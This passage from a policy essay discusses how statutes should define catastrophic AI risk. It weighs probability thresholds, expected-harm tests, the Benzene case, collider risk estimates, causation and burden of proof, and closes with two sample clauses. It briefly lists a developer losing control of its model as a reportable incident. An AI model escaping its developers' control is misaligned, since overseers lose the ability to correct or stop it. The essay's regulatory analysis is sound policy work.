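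If a statute's definition requires permanence, the drafter should spell it out, for instance as "recovery within 100 years is unlikely", because the experiments by Schubert and colleagues indirectly suggest that readers may overlook the single word "permanent".

Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate factor rather than a condition every case must meet. They ask whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society. An agency studying risks would learn more by answering those questions than by deciding whether a loss is permanent.

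### The case for a probability threshold

Suppose a company thinks its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than 50 deaths. Under California's wording, the company has to guess whether that chance is "material". If the statute set a 1% threshold instead, the company would know that the chance is too small to count. Two regulators applying that threshold to the same estimate would also reach the same result, whereas judges vary widely in the percentages they attach to phrases like "probable cause".

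A number also makes it harder to demand near-certainty, because "at least 1%" plainly includes unlikely harms. If the statute says "material" instead, a company could argue that a risk doesn't count until the harm is probable. Some readers might agree, just as many people take "sure" in a criminal trial to mean absolutely certain.

The experiments moderately support this case, but the numbers that helped mock jurors ranged from 51% to 91%, and people are much worse at handling probabilities below 1%.

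### Who estimates the chance, and how

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a risk meets it. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for calculating this probability. A 1% threshold would include AI if the legislature relied on the specialists' median estimate of extinction caused by AI in the forecasting tournament, but would exclude it if the legislature relied on the superforecasters' median.

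Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to critics who want policymakers to ignore AI risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson argues that experts can use past events, such as AI systems that pursued the wrong goal or species that drove others extinct, to estimate the chance of each step towards extinction, and then multiply those chances. The result is probably too imprecise for a statutory threshold. If there are three steps and each has a chance between 20% and 80%, the product could be anything from 0.8% to 51%.

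Tokson's main argument is for "maximin", choosing the policy with the best worst case, when a technology carries a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe. The argument doesn't need a precise estimate, so it is a good reason to regulate before anyone can measure the risk, and it supports a law without a numerical threshold. But it doesn't settle what "nontrivial" means, so a company would face much the same problem as with "material".

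People can also steer estimates. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the calculated chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that it was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing like this estimate in the technical analysis of the tests. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up. Even if the story is only partly true, it shows that an estimate can conveniently fall just below a threshold.

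People can change their risk estimates in good faith. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among 31 people already moderately familiar with the subject, one event led 39% to raise their estimate and 10% to lower it. Among the 32 who were highly familiar with it, 22% raised their estimate and 3% lowered it. Some experienced assessors therefore changed their estimates too, though they may be steadier as a group.

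A company could get below a 1% threshold without anyone changing their estimate of the total risk. If a model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, the company could divide that risk into four pathways of about 0.75% each and report that none reaches the threshold. The statute should require companies to combine the risk from all pathways.

A threshold may also discourage people from publishing estimates. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened, physicists calculated upper limits on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) explains that the public may mistake such a limit for an estimate of the actual chance. After the controversy over RHIC, the European laboratory CERN avoided giving probabilities for its own collider and told officials to describe the chance as zero rather than very small. A company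 would have a similar incentive under a 1% threshold, because publishing an estimate of 0.9% would invite an argument that the company could avoid by saying "we see no credible risk".

### A small chance of a million deaths

A fixed probability threshold can exclude the worst risks. For example, a law with a 1% threshold would cover a 60% chance of 60 deaths, which amounts to 36 expected deaths, but not a 0.1% chance of one million deaths, which amounts to 1,000.

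An expected-harm test avoids this by multiplying the chance by the harm. Kent applied one to RHIC. One group of physicists had put the chance of disaster over ten years at less than 1 in 50 million, which is comparable to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But with a world population of six billion, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

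The leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the chance by the world's population. Kent replies that any risk analysis has to consider how bad the outcomes are, and that a society that dislikes risk should regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certainty of the expected number of deaths. That seems right as a way to compare dangers, but a statute would also need a severity threshold. Otherwise the test would cover ordinary activities that often kill a few people at a time, such as driving.

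A statute could also set a probability threshold that falls as severity rises. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the general principle that a worse outcome deserves attention at a lower probability. If the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, it is equivalent to an expected-harm test. For example, "more than 10 expected deaths" means p × N > 10, or p > 10/N, where p is the probability of the event and N is the number of deaths it would cause. The threshold would then be 1% for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for a million deaths.

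A legislature could instead lower the required probability in steps as the number of deaths rises, which is easier to apply. The stepped test here requires a chance of at least 10% for up to 9,999 deaths, 0.1% for 10,000 to 999,999 deaths, and 1 in a million for a million deaths or more. The table compares the three tests on four risks, all of which exceed a severity threshold of 50 deaths. These figures are only for illustration.

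| Risk | Expected deaths | Fixed 1% threshold | More than 10 expected deaths | Stepped threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 60 deaths | 36 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 5% chance of 9,000 deaths | 450 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 0.1% chance of 1 million deaths | 1,000 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1 in 10 million chance of extinction | 800 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

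The stepped threshold gives odd results near its boundaries. It excludes a 5% chance of 9,000 deaths but includes a 0.1% chance of 10,000, which is only 10 expected deaths. Adding more steps would reduce the problem but make the law harder to use.

The expected-harm test has a different weakness, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging": even a minuscule chance of disaster will count if the disaster described is large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts this as a reasonable objection and suggests relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern. An agency could do that when choosing what to study, but a court deciding on a penalty would need more than their credentials. The stepped test gives the court a cutoff by requiring a chance of at least 1 in a million.

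Kent would set the limit much lower. British policy on nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaled in proportion to all of humanity, that limit becomes about 1 in 10^15 a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 1 in 10^22. Kent warns against giving in too readily to the objection that such limits are "impossibly Utopian". For AI, however, the objection seems sound. No developer could show that its model meets a limit of 1 in 10^15, so a regulator could not use the limit to tell one model from another.

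### How judges put numbers on "significant risk"

Judges sometimes supply rough numbers when a law doesn't. The U.S. workplace safety agency, OSHA, had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In the 1980 Benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit because OSHA had not first found that the old level posed a "significant" risk. The main opinion based this requirement partly on the law's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces.

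According to the opinion, a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a reasonable person might well call the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. But the opinion also said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Its choice of what counted as significant would be largely a matter of policy.

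Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) describes the decision as requiring OSHA to quantify the risk, and raises concerns about what this would mean for effects of climate change that are hard to measure. The opinion is more flexible than that summary suggests. Still, one in a thousand is a million times as likely as one in a billion, and an agency has to guess where between them a court would set the threshold. The opinion is also a weaker guide because only a plurality of the justices joined it.

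Its figures would be risky to copy into a law on existential risk because they describe one person's chance of dying. If eight billion people each independently ran a one in a billion risk of death, about eight of them would die. A one in a billion chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but extinction would kill everyone at once. Someone who cares especially about avoiding extinction could accept the first risk and reject the second.

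The decision also shows why a statute should specify who has to prove what. OSHA's policy had required industry to prove that a safe level of benzene existed. The opinion rejected this because Congress had not shifted the burden of proof to industry, as it had for some other toxic substances. Uncertainty counts against a company if it must prove that a chance is below the threshold, and in its favour if a regulator must prove that the chance is above it. When estimates range from 99% to zero, who has the burden of proof could easily matter more than whether the threshold is 1% or 0.1%.

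People may still apply a numerical threshold when a statute doesn't include one. The Delaney clause in American food law banned all cancer-causing additives in processed food. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture, this ban eventually gave way in practice to accepting an extra cancer risk of one in a million.

A legislature that wants to keep a qualitative risk word could borrow the Court's method and add an example: "A chance of 1 in 1,000 or more is material. A smaller chance may also be material if the harm would be very great." Companies would then know that a 1 in 1,000 chance counts, and the law would not automatically exclude a smaller chance of extinction. But readers might mistake the example for a fixed threshold, so a legislature should have the wording tested before relying on it.

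### A 2026 proposal for common AI thresholds

AI companies have mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI.

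For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but acknowledge that the figures measure different things. Their estimate is an annual total, mostly from many small attacks, while the threshold applies to a single incident. Their starting figure for global cybercrime could also be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are their own rough assumptions, so a court should not base a fine on the estimate.

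Under the proposed trigger, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once, in a fixed number of trials and with a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, so both would already have met it. An outside auditor can repeat such a test, which makes it a better basis for a legal duty than an estimate of annual harm. But the test measures only what a model can do, so it can't show how likely anyone is to suffer harm.

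Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any numerical estimate. Expected harm is therefore hardest to estimate for one of the dangers that could kill the most people, which is a good reason not to make expected harm the only test in a statute.

### The time period

A probability is hard to interpret without the period it covers. A 1% chance per century is about 1 in 10,000 a year. In the benzene case, an industry witness estimated at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years, which is 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker but about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career.

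Even physicists have misjudged how a small risk adds up over time. One group put the chance of disaster at the RHIC collider below 1 in 50 million over ten years, and concluded that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and if each carried the maximum chance, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed during that time.

The statute should also identify whose activity the probability covers. If ten companies each independently create a 0.9% chance of catastrophe, all of them are below a 1% threshold, but together they create a chance of about 8.6%.

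A definition used for penalties needs a short time frame, because a company can't foresee how people will use its model in 50 years, but one used for a study should cover a much longer period. When the US government revised its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, LawAI, a research organisation, recommended a minimum time frame. It also recommended defining "likely" effects so that they clearly include catastrophes with a very low likelihood. Including them is sensible in an analysis, but few readers would expect "likely" to cover the very unlikely. The wording "likely effects, and catastrophes however unlikely" would be clearer.

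### Causation

A law can count harm from any cause, only harm to which a company materially contributed, or only harm that would not have happened without the company's product (the "but for" test). Counting harm from any cause suits a study. The "but for" test works for a single attack, but Gomez and colleagues found that it fails for harm that accumulates. Nobody can tell whether one conversation with a chatbot caused a user's psychological illness, although a pattern may be visible across many thousands of users.

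Gomez and colleagues therefore group incidents that share a root cause and assess them together. In their stress test of ten cases, this grouping allowed them to catch a case in which sexual deepfakes peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. A statute can do something similar by replacing "a single incident" with "an incident, or a series of incidents with the same cause". The ten unconnected poisonings described earlier would then probably count together, since the same model had given all ten people the same instructions.

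### Examples, exclusions and revision

A list of examples makes a definition easier to apply. If a statute orders a study, the list should be open, and the statute should tell the agency to look for other hazards too. Otherwise the agency may assess only the listed hazards, as RAND did. If a statute imposes a penalty, a closed list gives companies fair notice but will miss dangers that nobody foresaw.

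Lists work especially well for incidents that call for action before anyone is hurt. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for three AI incidents: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer losing control of its model. They read SB 53 as requiring a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death, injury or property damage, which the developer may never find out about. Their own procedure is also imperfect, since it discarded an alleged ricin plot that they describe as a near miss.

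Exclusions belong mainly in penalty provisions. A legislature may have good reasons not to punish lawful government work or the publication of information that is already public. But a study with the same exclusions could leave out a military AI system simply because it was legal.

Definitions also need revision as people learn more. The Benzene opinion noted that OSHA could monitor workers exposed below the legal limit to check its assumptions, and lower the limit if they proved wrong. AI thresholds may become outdated much faster. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that "many models already" meet its threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons if the threshold is read literally. Anthropic said that this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording.

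A company can drop its own definition if the wording turns out badly, but a legislature shouldn't let the people it regulates drop a statutory one. One solution is to keep the severity threshold in the statute and put technical tests in a schedule that a regulator can update after public consultation. New tests should apply only to later releases, so that nobody is penalized under a rule that did not exist at the time. As Kent advised for collider experiments, people with no stake in the result should help agree on the limits before anyone needs them.

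### Two illustrative clauses

These clauses are illustrations, not tested drafts. The first is for a law that tells an agency to study risks.

> "Global catastrophe" means an event or series of events that causes at least 10 million deaths above the normal number within ten years, reduces the human population below 5,000, or places most of the world under a government that its subjects have no realistic means of replacing. "Global catastrophic risk" means any chance, however small, of a global catastrophe from any cause within the next 100 years, even if nobody can estimate that chance. The agency shall decide which risks to study first and publish its reasons.

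The words "above the normal number" keep out existing causes of death such as cancer, and the population limit brings in universal sterility.

The second clause is for a law that penalises the release of dangerous AI models.

> "Mass-casualty incident" means an incident, or a series of incidents with the same cause, that begins within 12 months of a model's release and kills more than 50 people. A model poses a "prohibited risk" if it passes a test listed in the Schedule, or if the independent assessor estimates that its release would add (a) at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass-casualty incident, or (b) at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a mass-casualty incident that kills more than one million people. A developer must obtain the assessor's report before releasing a model, and is liable if it releases a model that the report identifies as posing a prohibited risk.

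Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can help small groups design a pathogen. The assessor thinks the release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. Both clauses cover this risk, but the second covers it only under paragraph (b), because the chance is too small for paragraph (a).

Now suppose the assessor concludes that there is too little evidence for any estimate, as Anterola and colleagues did for biological weapons. The first clause still applies. The second applies only if the model passes a test in the Schedule, and if no test there covers pathogen design, the developer can release the model without a penalty. The regulator could use the agency's research to write such a test, but the test would come too late for a model already released.
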